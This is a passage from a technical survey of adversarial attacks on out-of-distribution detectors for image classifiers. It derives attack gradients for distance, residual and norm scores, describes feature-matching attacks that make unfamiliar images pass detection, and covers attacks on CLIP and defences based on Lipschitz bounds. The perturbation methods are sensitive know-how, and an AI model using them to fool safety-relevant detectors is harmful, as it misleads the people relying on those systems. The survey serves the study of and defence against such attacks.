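$$L_{\text{mean}} = -\tfrac12\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_z L_{\text{mean}} = m_c - z$$

The gradient points from the feature to the mean. Gradients with respect to z and h are the same because centring only subtracts a constant. The Euclidean score uses the distance rather than its square, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. PGD keeps only the gradient's signs, so the distance and its square give the same attack. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) uses this gradient with any target vector in place of the mean.

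For the Mahalanobis score, the gradient is $2\Sigma_W^{-1}(m_c - z)$. It still pulls towards the class mean, but most strongly along the directions in which familiar features vary least. The relative Mahalanobis score adds $2\Sigma_0^{-1}z$ to the gradient, which pushes away from the global mean, so the score peaks slightly beyond the class mean. In one dimension, with a within-class variance of 1 and a total variance of 10, the peak is 11% farther from the global mean than the class mean is.

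Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked both scores on a vision transformer used to tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The attack reduced the Mahalanobis distance of one CIFAR-10 image of an aeroplane from about 2,800 to about 600, which is lower than the distance of about 1,000 for a typical CIFAR-100 image.

To attack a residual score, the attacker shrinks the part of the feature outside the ID subspace:

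$$L_{\text{res}} = -\tfrac12\lVert z_\perp\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_z L_{\text{res}} = -z_\perp$$

This leaves the part inside the subspace alone. NECO's score is the share of the norm inside the subspace, so it responds to both parts. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_z \frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z_\perp\rVert^2\,Pz - \lVert Pz\rVert^2\,z_\perp}{\lVert Pz\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert^3}$$

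which lengthens the inside part and shortens the outside part. It is at right angles to z, so it turns the feature towards the subspace without stretching it.

The norm has the simplest objective:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_z L_{\text{norm}} = z$$

To raise the norm, the attacker pushes the feature straight away from the global mean. The attack has no target point, and the norm has no upper limit. The push also lengthens the residual in proportion.

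The other scores combine these three movements. In the table, $\hat z$ is z scaled to length 1, $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class c, and $\bar n$ is the average of the unit vectors pointing from each decision boundary into the region of the predicted class. The table omits positive factors that multiply a whole direction.

| Score | Direction in feature space that raises it |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to a mean | $m_c - z$ |
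| Mahalanobis | $\Sigma_W^{-1}(m_c - z)$ |
| Relative Mahalanobis | $\Sigma_W^{-1}(m_c - z) + \Sigma_0^{-1}z$ |
| Residual | $-z_\perp$ |
| NECO, and the angle in EPA | $\lVert z_\perp\rVert^2\,Pz - \lVert Pz\rVert^2\,z_\perp$ |
| ViM | $\sum_c p_c w_c - \alpha\, z_\perp/\lVert z_\perp\rVert$ |
| Feature norm | $z$ |
| NCI, without its norm term | $w_{\hat y} - (w_{\hat y}^\top \hat z)\,\hat z$ |
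| fDBD | $\bar n - s_{\text{fDBD}}\,\hat z$ |

Neural collapse makes several of these directions more similar, because each class's weight vector lines up with its centred mean. ViM's logit term then pulls the feature towards the means of the most probable classes, and NCI's angle term turns it towards the mean of the predicted class. In fDBD, $\bar n$ also lines up with the predicted class's mean, because the weight vectors are then symmetric and sum to zero.

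### A worked example

Suppose a network has three classes and three features. The centred class means lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, at radius 10 and 120° apart, with one of them at (10, 0, 0). An OOD image has the centred feature (2, 1, 4). Its distance to the mean at (10, 0, 0) is $\sqrt{8^2+1^2+4^2} = 9$, and its distances to the other two means are about 11.1 and 12.6. Its residual, the height above the plane, is 4.

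Suppose the attacker can move the feature by at most 6 in any direction. The table compares the three objectives.

| Attack | Feature afterwards | Distance to mean | Residual | In-plane share | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 4) | 9 | 4 | 0.488 | 4.58 |
| Remove the residual | (2, 1, 0) | 8.06 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Raise the norm | (4.62, 2.31, 9.24) | 10.94 | 9.24 | 0.488 | 10.58 |
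| Move towards the mean | (7.33, 0.33, 1.33) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.984 | 7.46 |

Removing the residual takes 4 of the 6 units and gives a perfect share, but it halves the norm. Using the other 2 units to push outwards within the plane would raise the norm to 4.24, still below its starting value. Raising the norm more than doubles the residual and moves the feature farther from the mean. Moving towards the mean covers two thirds of the distance and improves all four measures.

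Now suppose four detectors each apply one test to a feature. The tests require a distance of at most 4, a residual of at most 2, a share of at least 0.95 and a norm of at least 7. The original feature fails all four. Removing its residual makes it pass the residual and share tests, while raising its norm makes it pass only the norm test. Moving it towards the mean makes it pass all four, so it also gets past a detector that requires every test to pass.

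The result doesn't depend much on the numbers. If the feature moves a fraction t of the way to a class mean in the ID subspace, its distance and residual both shrink to 1 − t times their original values. The share also rises, as long as the in-plane part of the feature doesn't point away from the chosen mean. Under neural collapse, the nearest mean always meets this condition. The centred means have equal length, so the nearest one has the largest inner product with the feature, and they sum to zero, so this product can't be negative.

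The norm is the exception, because in the example it dips very slightly at first and passes its starting value only after the feature has moved 0.22. An attacker who followed the gradient of the norm alone would therefore not start in this direction. If an OOD feature is already longer than the class mean, moving to the mean shortens it, but the new length is still normal for familiar images, and the attacker only needs a score above the threshold.

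### Choosing a target class

The nearest class mean is a natural first target, but a mean farther away in feature space may take a smaller change to the pixels to reach. With ten classes, the attacker can run the attack once for each and keep the best result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks aimed at a particular class are sometimes easier to formulate than attacks with no target.

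The choice of distance measure may matter little when the attacker has no fixed limit on pixel changes. In their 2016 experiments on face recognition, Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs of six people who were not in the dataset to match the average feature vector of each of the 2,622 people who were. Every attempt succeeded, whether the system measured Euclidean distance or the angle between vectors. They limited each attempt to 500 steps but set no fixed pixel budget. Some faces needed more visible changes than others, probably because they were more distinctive.

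How often an attack succeeds depends on what it aims for within a class. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax, a detector that compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class. They started from two patterned images that people can't recognise and two images of random noise, all of which OpenMax had rejected. When they aimed for extreme logits (100 for the target class and −100 for every other), they reached between 73% and 82% of the 1,000 classes. When they aimed for the class's average logits, they reached between 95% and 98%. Extreme logits make a classifier very confident, but they are far from those that familiar images produce.

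Fixing the class before starting is also safer. When Borji strengthened the Mahalanobis penalty in his attack, the share of images that kept their original label fell from 99% to 11%, which is about chance for ten classes. The strong penalty may have pulled features to whichever class was easiest to reach, since nothing in the penalty tied them to the original one.

### Scores with kinks and jumps

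A score that uses the nearest class mean isn't smooth everywhere. Its gradient points to the currently closest mean and changes direction abruptly when a different one becomes closest. An attack can then alternate between two classes and make little progress towards either. Fixing the target class prevents this.

Nearest-neighbour scores jump more often. Write $u$ for the feature vector scaled to length 1. For as long as its k-th neighbour $u_{(k)}$ stays the same, the score rises fastest in the direction

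$$u_{(k)} - (u^\top u_{(k)})\,u$$

which turns the feature towards the neighbour. After a small step, a different stored image may be in k-th place, perhaps from another class.

A simpler attack ignores the ranking and aims for one stored image in a dense part of a cluster. Let $u_i$ be its scaled feature and $D_k(u_i)$ the distance from it to its k-th closest stored feature, counting itself. If the attack brings the OOD feature u within r of $u_i$, the triangle inequality gives

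$$D_k(u) \le r + D_k(u_i)$$

For example, if the stored image's fiftieth-nearest neighbour is 0.2 away and the attacked feature is 0.1 from the stored image, the attacked feature's fiftieth-nearest neighbour is at most 0.3 away, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate the ranking.

Sabour and colleagues found that, on six networks, between 71% and 91% of the attacked images had the same three nearest neighbours as the image they imitated, and at least 95% shared two of the three.

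Some detectors contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard remedy of using the real step to compute the score and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. They also warn against substitute objectives whose best value doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Distance to a class mean is a reliable substitute for the Euclidean score because the two improve together, but it is a poor one for a norm score that accepts only unusually long features, since reaching the mean can shorten the feature.

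### Why matching features defeats every score at once

Moving to a class mean did well on all four measures in the example. A stronger version of the attack copies the features of a particular familiar image. The argument that it defeats every score computed from h(x) alone has three premises:

1. The detector's decision depends on the image only through h(x).
2. The detector accepts some familiar image $x_{\text{ID}}$.
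3. A permitted perturbation δ of the OOD image gives $h(x_{\text{OOD}} + \delta) = h(x_{\text{ID}})$.

The two images then have identical feature vectors, so the detector, which accepts the familiar image, also accepts the attacked one. The classifier's last layer also receives the same input for both, so it gives them the same logits and label. If the familiar image is a stop sign, the system labels the attacked mailbox a stop sign.

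The first premise holds for distances, residuals, norms and nearest neighbours, and also for softmax confidence and ViM, because the logits are computed from h(x). *MahaVar* (2026) proposes a score based on how an input's Mahalanobis distances vary from class to class. If it measures those distances on h(x), the argument applies to it as well.

Ensembles are vulnerable too, because if each of ten scores depends only on h(x), then so does their average, a majority vote, or the output of a second network trained on all ten. The argument holds even if the detector has no gradients and the attacker doesn't know its formula. The attacker needs access only to the network that computes the features.

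The second premise almost always holds, since the usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. It also explains why a real image is a safer target than a class mean. In 512 dimensions, features that follow a Gaussian distribution around their mean have squared Mahalanobis distances of about 512, give or take 32. Hardly any familiar image lies at the mean, so a detector could reject inputs that are too close to it. But a detector that accepts a real image must also accept any input with exactly the same features.

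The third premise is an empirical matter, and Sabour and colleagues provided the first substantial evidence for it. They took a source image $I_s$ and a "guide" image $I_g$, and solved

$$\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert I - I_s\rVert_\infty < \delta$$

where $\phi_k$ is the output of layer k. Most of their tests used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, and its last hidden layer of 4,096 features. With a budget of 10 brightness levels, people could see no trace of the guide in the altered image. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's label.

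The copied features also looked ordinary. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to features near the guide and found that the altered image was about as likely under it as the guide's natural neighbours were. Images from an older kind of attack, which aims only to change the label, did not fit in with their neighbours this way. Tramèr and colleagues later found that feature matching was effective against many detectors of adversarial images.

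Some natural images meet or nearly meet the third premise without any perturbation. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), dogs are an unfamiliar class whose features overlap almost entirely with those of cats, a known class.

Sabour and colleagues' evidence does not fully establish the premise. Most of their source images came from classes the network was trained on, so the attack mainly moved images from one familiar cluster to another. The match was also only approximate, although that is enough for many scores. Euclidean distance, the residual and the norm can each change by at most r when the feature moves by r, so a copy whose feature is within r of an accepted image's feature also passes if that image cleared the threshold by at least r.

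The Mahalanobis score is more sensitive to matching errors. An error of 0.5 along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 25 to the squared distance if the target is the class mean. When clusters are tight, an attacker therefore has to match the target more accurately, at least along the directions in which familiar features hardly vary. The attacker can prioritize those directions by weighting the matching objective with $\Sigma_W^{-1}$.

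### Attacks on vision foundation models

*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) applied this approach to foundation models, large networks that people reuse for many tasks, often without retraining. One of these, CLIP, places images and captions in the same feature space. A user can sort pictures of pets by comparing each picture's features with those of captions such as "this is a photo of a beagle". The caption's features take the place of a class mean.

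This also gives the attacker a target without any training images. For an image x and the caption y of a chosen class, the attack maximises

$$\cos\big(v(x+\delta),\,t(y)\big) - \lambda\cos\big(v(x+\delta),\,v(x)\big)$$

where v and t are CLIP's image and text features and λ is 0.25. The first term moves the image towards the caption. The second moves it away from its starting features. The attack doesn't strictly need the second term, but Inkawhich and colleagues included it because it helps the images fool models other than the one under attack.

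The attack started from random noise, ran for 500 steps, and was tested on a detector that scores an image by how clearly it matches one of the task's captions. When the attack could use the model's gradients, the detector accepted all 1,000 altered noise images, and the model gave each one the chosen label. The AUROC was close to 0%, meaning the detector nearly always scored the noise as more familiar than real photographs of the known classes.

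Access to gradients is a realistic assumption, because anyone can download the most popular models and an attacker can guess from public download counts which one a system uses. The attacker also needs the name of only one class. The experiment is less informative about the mailbox, because Inkawhich and colleagues left natural starting images to future work, and an attacker who can start from noise has far more freedom than one who must disguise a particular object.

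Later attacks on these models mostly aim to disrupt them. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) damages both CLIP's final features and its attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of an image. *PA-Attack* (2026) steers features towards a prototype, as an OOD→ID attack does, but picks the prototype least similar to the original image. This suits an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, whereas one who only wants an input accepted can use whichever prototype is easiest to reach.

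### Where the argument stops

The first premise fails for a detector that also uses earlier layers. Two images can match in the last hidden layer but differ in earlier ones, and Sabour and colleagues found that the earlier layers of their altered images still resembled the source. Early layers are also harder to copy. With a budget of 10, the remaining distance averaged 66% in CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, compared with 12% in the last hidden layer. In a plain feedforward network, an exact copy of an early layer would make every later layer match too.

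A detector can escape the argument and still lose to an ordinary gradient attack. The full version of Lee and colleagues' detector computes a Mahalanobis score $M_\ell$ at several layers and combines them into a probability that the input is familiar:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x) + b)}}$$

Chen and colleagues attack p directly. Their gradient sums the contributions from all the layers, each passed back through its own Jacobian and weighted by $\alpha_\ell$. They omit the small adjustment the detector makes to every image before scoring it, so the attack is not tailored to the complete detector. Borji's two-layer objective reduced detection to zero for every Mahalanobis-type detector he tried, including those on the earlier layer.

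A second network is a different kind of obstacle because an image whose features match a stop sign in one network may have quite different features in another. On average, 54% of Sabour and colleagues' altered images also fooled networks other than the one they attacked, but those networks usually didn't assign them the guide's label. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses such differences by passing images to a separate CLIP model, whose features shift noticeably under perturbations people can hardly see.

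If the attacker knows about the second network, the argument applies to the two feature vectors together. One perturbation must match both, which is a stricter version of the third premise. When several networks each produce a score, Fort attacks the average score, which requires only the average of the scores' gradients.

Attackers can also fool a detector when they have no access to its network. Inkawhich and colleagues built their noise images with two CLIP models from one developer and tested them on a CLIP model from another. That model's detector accepted 69% of the images when the task was recognising pets and 83% when it was recognising 20 ImageNet classes.

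The researchers also tried the opposite attack, altering familiar images so that their features moved away from where they started. Attacks built on CLIP also caused detectors that use features from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions, to reject familiar images. This kind of attack is easier because the features only have to leave a region, not reach a particular one.

The argument also doesn't cover scores that use several versions of the image. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* takes the median score over many noisy copies and adds a bonus if the copies agree. Even if an attack matches h(x) at one point, the features of the noisy copies can still differ.

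Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked a detector that measured how an image's logits changed under noise. The attack optimized images to match a class's average logits both with and without noise. With one noise setting and a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean images, the detector's success rate fell from 99.9% to 2.2%. This shows that an attacker can imitate behaviour under noise. But the attack altered familiar images to change their labels, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same with an OOD image.

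The budget may also be too small for the features to reach their target. When Sabour and colleagues cut theirs from 10 brightness levels to 5, the remaining distance in the last hidden layer rose from 12% to 32%. Their method also failed on some handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs until they allowed changes large enough for traces of the guide to show. On a network trained further on photographic styles, the search often stopped well short of the guide.

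An attacker can fool a detector that relies on one score even if they can't move the feature far enough for feature matching to work. In the worked example, suppose the attacker can move the feature by only 3 instead of 6. Moving it towards the mean leaves a distance of 6, a residual of 2.67, a share of 0.87 and a norm of 5.42, so the input fails all four tests. But using the same 3 units to shrink the residual cuts it to 1, which passes the residual test, and using them to raise the norm brings it to 7.58, which passes the norm test.

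## Why inputs far from the training data can reach the class clusters

A small perturbation can move an unfamiliar image into a class cluster only if it changes the network's features a lot. The usual explanation for this sensitivity has three parts. Training constrains the features of familiar images much more than those of unfamiliar ones. An image contains so many pixel values that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large movement in feature space. The last layer mainly keeps information that separates the known classes, so it discards much of the evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

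### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Neural collapse describes only training images, but a network can also map unfamiliar images to features close to theirs, a problem called feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues named it in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), where they introduced DUQ, a detector that scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre. They pointed out that nothing in DUQ's training controls what happens away from the training data.

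Neural collapse and feature collapse can each occur without the other. A network could map every dog image to a single point and every unfamiliar image somewhere else (neural collapse alone), or it could spread dog images widely and still mix unfamiliar images in with them (feature collapse alone).

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates feature collapse with a network trained to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both clouds ended up on top of one of them.

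The same paper examines deep kernel learning, which places a distance-based probability model on top of a network's features. With no attacker involved, one such model classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy but had an AUROC of 49.8% against SVHN, no better than chance, while another had an AUROC of 87.6%.

Features of unfamiliar inputs may stay out of the class clusters but still lie close to the subspace that familiar features occupy. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted features from a CIFAR-10 network that they had fine-tuned with outlier exposure (extra training on examples labelled as unfamiliar). The features of images from SVHN, an unfamiliar dataset, lay almost entirely in that subspace. They left it only after Wu and colleagues added a loss that penalised any alignment with the class weight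 vectors.

This pattern fits poorly with NC5, the hypothesis behind NECO that OOD features become orthogonal to the class means on average. The evidence is a plot of a few dimensions for two classes, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis. But where the pattern holds, an attacker has little residual to remove and can use the perturbation budget to move features within the subspace.

### Many small changes to the pixels

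Suppose that raising any one of an image's n pixel values by one unit shifts its features by either +a or −a along some direction in feature space. If every pixel value changes by ε with a random sign, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about $a\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knows the gradient can choose the signs so that none of the shifts cancel, and the total is $a\varepsilon n$.

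The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore $\sqrt{n}$. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks. Real features respond to some pixels more than others, which reduces the advantage.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects of random noise and adversarial attacks on collapsed networks. The researchers trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the training images barely disturbed the collapse. A ten-step PGD attack on the same images with a budget of 8/255, which changes an image by about the same amount overall or less, destroyed it. Grouped by true class, the attacked images formed neither tight clusters nor a symmetric arrangement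 of means.

Su and colleagues first used PGD to push images away from their correct label without choosing a new one. When they grouped the resulting features by the label the network now gave, each group's average pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class. They call this "cluster leaping". They then targeted the attack, sending each class to the next one in the list. Every attack produced the intended label, and the equal angles between class averages reappeared. The averages still had unequal lengths, and individual features were more spread out than clean ones.

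These measurements show that attacked features reach the right direction, which would be enough to pass a test based on angles, but not how many get close enough to a class mean to pass a test based on distance. An attack that minimised distance would probably do better on the distance test, since this one optimised only the label.

Su and colleagues attacked training images, so their results are only indirect evidence about OOD→ID attacks. If the centred class means have length R, two of them are $R\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart, or about 1.49R with ten classes. An OOD feature near the global mean is about R from every class mean, so it has to move about a third less than a feature going from one cluster to another. But changing the pixels of an unfamiliar image may move its features less. Fort's attack on the CIFAR-10 aeroplane is direct evidence that the features can move far enough, because the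 attacked image ended up closer to a class mean than typical familiar images are.

### How far a feature can move

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its features and the change in the image that caused it. For any two images,

$$\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Suppose a detector accepts any input whose features lie within r of a class mean, and an OOD image starts at distance D from the nearest mean. In this calculation ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ. The features can then move by at most Lε, and the triangle inequality gives, for every class c,

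$$\lVert h(x+\delta) - \mu_c\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert h(x) - \mu_c\rVert - L\varepsilon \;\ge\; D - L\varepsilon$$

If $L\varepsilon < D - r$, the right-hand side is greater than r and no permitted perturbation can get the image accepted.

With D = 9, r = 3 and ε = 0.5, the features have to move at least 6 to enter the cluster, so L must be at least 12. The starting distance of 9 and the movement of 6 are the same as in the earlier worked example. Only the relative sizes of L, D and r matter, since doubling every feature doubles all three.

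The attack must fail if L is below 12, but it may also fail when L is higher, because the network may be most sensitive at some other image or in a direction that leads away from every cluster. Ruling out an attack on a particular image only requires bounding the network's sensitivity within the attacker's budget around that image, and this bound may be much lower than the one for the whole network.

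The condition is much harder to meet for large images. A pixel budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of about 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image, so with the same D and r, L must be below about 3.5. In a 224 by 224 image, the same budget allows a change of about 12.2, so L must be below 0.49.

Ordinary training doesn't enforce such limits. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found that single batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations inside a network, had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12. About 95% of the constants for individual channels were above 1. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper limit on how much they can stretch a change, so three layers with a constant of 4 could stretch it by up to 64 times. The actual stretch may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks.

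### Networks that preserve distances

Lowering L doesn't solve the problem on its own. A network that gave every image the same features would have a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no attacker could change an image's features. But unfamiliar images would already have the same features as familiar ones, so D in the condition above would also be zero.

Work on feature collapse therefore asks for two limits at once, known as a bi-Lipschitz condition:

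$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit guards against feature collapse by keeping different images apart. The upper limit is the one that restrains an attacker.

The lower limit would also restrain an attacker if a network could satisfy it. Suppose an OOD image is at least a distance d from every training image. If the attacker moves it by a distance ε, it is still at least d − ε from all of them, so its features are at least $L_1(d-\varepsilon)$ from theirs. The attacker therefore could not copy a training image's features exactly with any ε smaller than d.

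DUQ encourages both limits by penalising gradients of its output that are too large or too small. When van Amersfoort and colleagues penalised only large gradients, the detector became confident in regions with no training data. They say their explanation for the two-sided penalty is speculative, because a penalty on the gradient's length has no effect in directions at right angles to it.

Their later paper instead uses residual blocks with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch their input. A residual block computes x + g(x), where x is its input and g is the function its layers compute. If g has a Lipschitz constant k below 1, two inputs at distance d leave the block at a distance between (1 − k)d and (1 + k)d. Spectral normalisation keeps k small.

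With this constraint, the deep kernel model's AUROC rose from 49.8% to 95.9%. The constrained model was also a different type of network, so the constraint may not account for all of the gain. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections. It also found that training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent feature collapse.

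These results are for unattacked images, and the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If k is 0.9, the eight successive blocks of a ResNet-18 could shrink a distance by a factor of 100 million or stretch it by a factor of about 170. Researchers also don't usually enforce such a limit strictly. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most work in this area finds that detection improves when the Lipschitz constant is allowed to exceed 1.

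That paper also shows that networks that reduce an image's resolution, as nearly all image classifiers do, can't be bi-Lipschitz. Under fairly mild conditions, their residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the images, but finer detail can disappear. The 2022 paper on distance-awareness answers that a network can roughly preserve the distances between natural images even with far fewer dimensions. This may well be true, but it may not hold for attacked images, which don't have to resemble natural ones.

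### What the last layer discards

A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features inevitably loses some information, and two very different images can have identical features. At any image, there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which small pixel changes leave the features unchanged.

Training determines which differences between inputs a classifier's features preserve. In a toy example from a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, each input has two values, both normally between about −3 and 3, and only the sign of the first determines the class. The best classifier ignores the second value, so it treats the input (1, 1000) as an ordinary member of its class. A detector should flag the 1,000 if the values are medical measurements, but the classifier is right to ignore it if the second value is the temperature on a distant planet. No one can tell from the training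 labels which case applies.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) covers networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Yang and colleagues prove that such a network keeps no information about the domain if it compresses its input as far as the classification task allows. This is because knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another when every training image is an X-ray. The proof assumes that the domain features are independent of the class features and that the compression is complete, which Yang and colleagues accept may not happen in practice.

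Their experiments suggest that classification training removes some of the useful evidence. Networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the usual 95% threshold, while a pretrained network with no further training accepted only 0.9% of images from outside the domain. However, the pretrained network also accepted 79.7% of images that showed unfamiliar classes within the domain, which is why people still train on the narrow domain.

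Collapsed features still hold some of this evidence. For each class, *CORE* (2026) computed the average direction of the residual over training images, then measured how closely each new image's residual matched the direction for its predicted class. Familiar images matched better than OOD images in all five settings. The gap in cosine similarity was between 0.05 and 0.09 for convolutional networks and about 0.3 for two vision transformers. A detector that uses this signal should catch more natural OOD images, but it gives no protection against feature matching, which copies the residual too.

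Early layers retain evidence of an attacked image's true class that the last layer has lost. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean at each layer of an ordinary network. This method was still right for about 40% of the images in early layers, while the network's own output was wrong for all of them. In those early layers, attacked and clean images also clustered equally tightly. But the attack was designed only to change the output. An attack designed against an early layer's class means could do much better, so the 40% doesn't measure how well a detector built on that layer would withstand attack.

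Discarding information can both help and hinder an attacker. If the features don't depend on colour, the attacker doesn't need to disguise a mailbox's colour, but also can't move the features by changing it. In the Lipschitz condition, lost information tends to reduce D, because the unfamiliar image starts closer to the clusters, while high sensitivity increases L. A network can have both weaknesses at once if its features stay the same across large differences in some directions but change sharply with tiny differences in others.

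### Do tighter clusters protect the detector?

Papyan and colleagues suggested in their original paper on neural collapse that it makes classifiers more robust, and Ben Ammar and colleagues repeat the claim. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020) gives the intuition that when classes are compact and well separated, the decision boundary can run through the wide gaps between them, far from any image.

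Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, made the argument precise. For a classifier that picks the nearer of two class centres, they proved that an image closer to $\mu_1$ keeps its label under any perturbation with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{\lVert h(x)-\mu_2\rVert^2 - \lVert h(x)-\mu_1\rVert^2}{2L\,\lVert\mu_2-\mu_1\rVert}$$

Apart from L, the right-hand side is the distance from the feature to the boundary midway between the centres. Pulling features towards their own centre increases this distance. Alfarra and colleagues trained networks this way without any attacked images. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, these networks were 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate under a PGD attack than adversarially trained ones.

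That PGD attack used the ordinary classification loss, which can make networks of this type look more robust than they are. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, trained features to gather tightly around fixed, widely spaced centres and reported much better robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit in such a network was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, which makes the classification loss very hard to optimise. They replaced it with the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The apparent robustness was largely due to gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradients are not useful. An OOD→ID attacker would use the same distance-based attack against a distance score.

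Both results concern familiar images that change class, so neither settles the question for detectors. Tighter clusters make a detector more robust to one attack and less robust to the other. The earlier example had L = 12 and an OOD image at distance 9. We can add an ID image whose distance from its class mean is a third of the acceptance radius. Dividing the distance the features must move by L gives the smallest pixel change that could work.

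| Acceptance radius | OOD→ID attack | ID→OOD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Shrinking each cluster to a single point increases the distance an OOD→ID attacker must move an input's features by only half, because most of that distance lies outside the cluster. It also leaves no room for variation in the features of ID images. In 512 dimensions, halving a cluster's radius divides its volume by $2^{512}$, but the smaller volume matters only if features are picked at random, and an attacker follows the gradient instead.

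The table is also based on the assumption that the acceptance radius shrinks along with the training clusters. Su and colleagues confirm earlier findings that test images don't collapse the way training images do, so a threshold that accepts 95% of new ID images may have to stay fairly loose. Even training images collapse less when the task is hard. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that within-class variation is about a ten-thousandth of between-class variation for handwritten digits, but is larger than between-class variation for a reduced version of ImageNet.

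Strong collapse may also force the network to be more sensitive. If two training images from different classes are 5 apart in pixel space and their features sit exactly on class means 17.3 apart, as in the worked example, L must be at least about 3.5. A less collapsed network could place both images' features partway between the means, which would allow a smaller L. This is only a lower limit on L, and it does not constrain the network's sensitivity around OOD images.

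The Mahalanobis score becomes very steep as the variance within classes shrinks. This gives the attacker a larger gradient but also a larger total to bring down, and reducing a deviation from 9 to 3 removes 89% of its contribution whatever the variance. The smaller variance mainly matters because it shrinks the acceptance region. If the threshold stays the same, cutting the variance to a hundredth narrows the region to a tenth of its width. An OOD→ID attacker then has to aim more precisely, and a much smaller change in its features is enough to get an ID image rejected.

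Networks trained to resist attacks provide another test of the link. Su and colleagues repeated their measurements on networks trained with adversarial training and with TRADES. Adversarial training uses attacked versions of the training images. TRADES combines a loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

| Training | Clean training images collapse | Attacked training images collapse | Classifier resists attacks |
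|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial | Yes | Yes, less tightly | Partly |
| TRADES | No | No | Partly |

Under adversarial training, the means of the clean and attacked images formed the same symmetric arrangement. Under TRADES, the measures of collapse were about ten times worse and the arrangement never appeared, although the network fully fitted its training data. So a classifier can be collapsed and fragile, collapsed and fairly robust, or fairly robust without collapse. How tightly clean images cluster is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed.

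The evidence that collapse helps detection is better for unaltered OOD images. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) strengthened collapse at the end of a network by adding two frozen layers with a symmetric structure (*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*). In a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, detection from these layers had an average FPR95 of 65.1% over eight OOD datasets, compared with 87.6% from the less collapsed layer before them. The detector computed its score from logits, not distances.

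In their results, stronger collapse did not always go with a lower FPR95. Using one frozen layer instead of two made collapse slightly stronger but raised FPR95 to 87.4%. In a small vision transformer, their method lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though collapse became slightly weaker.

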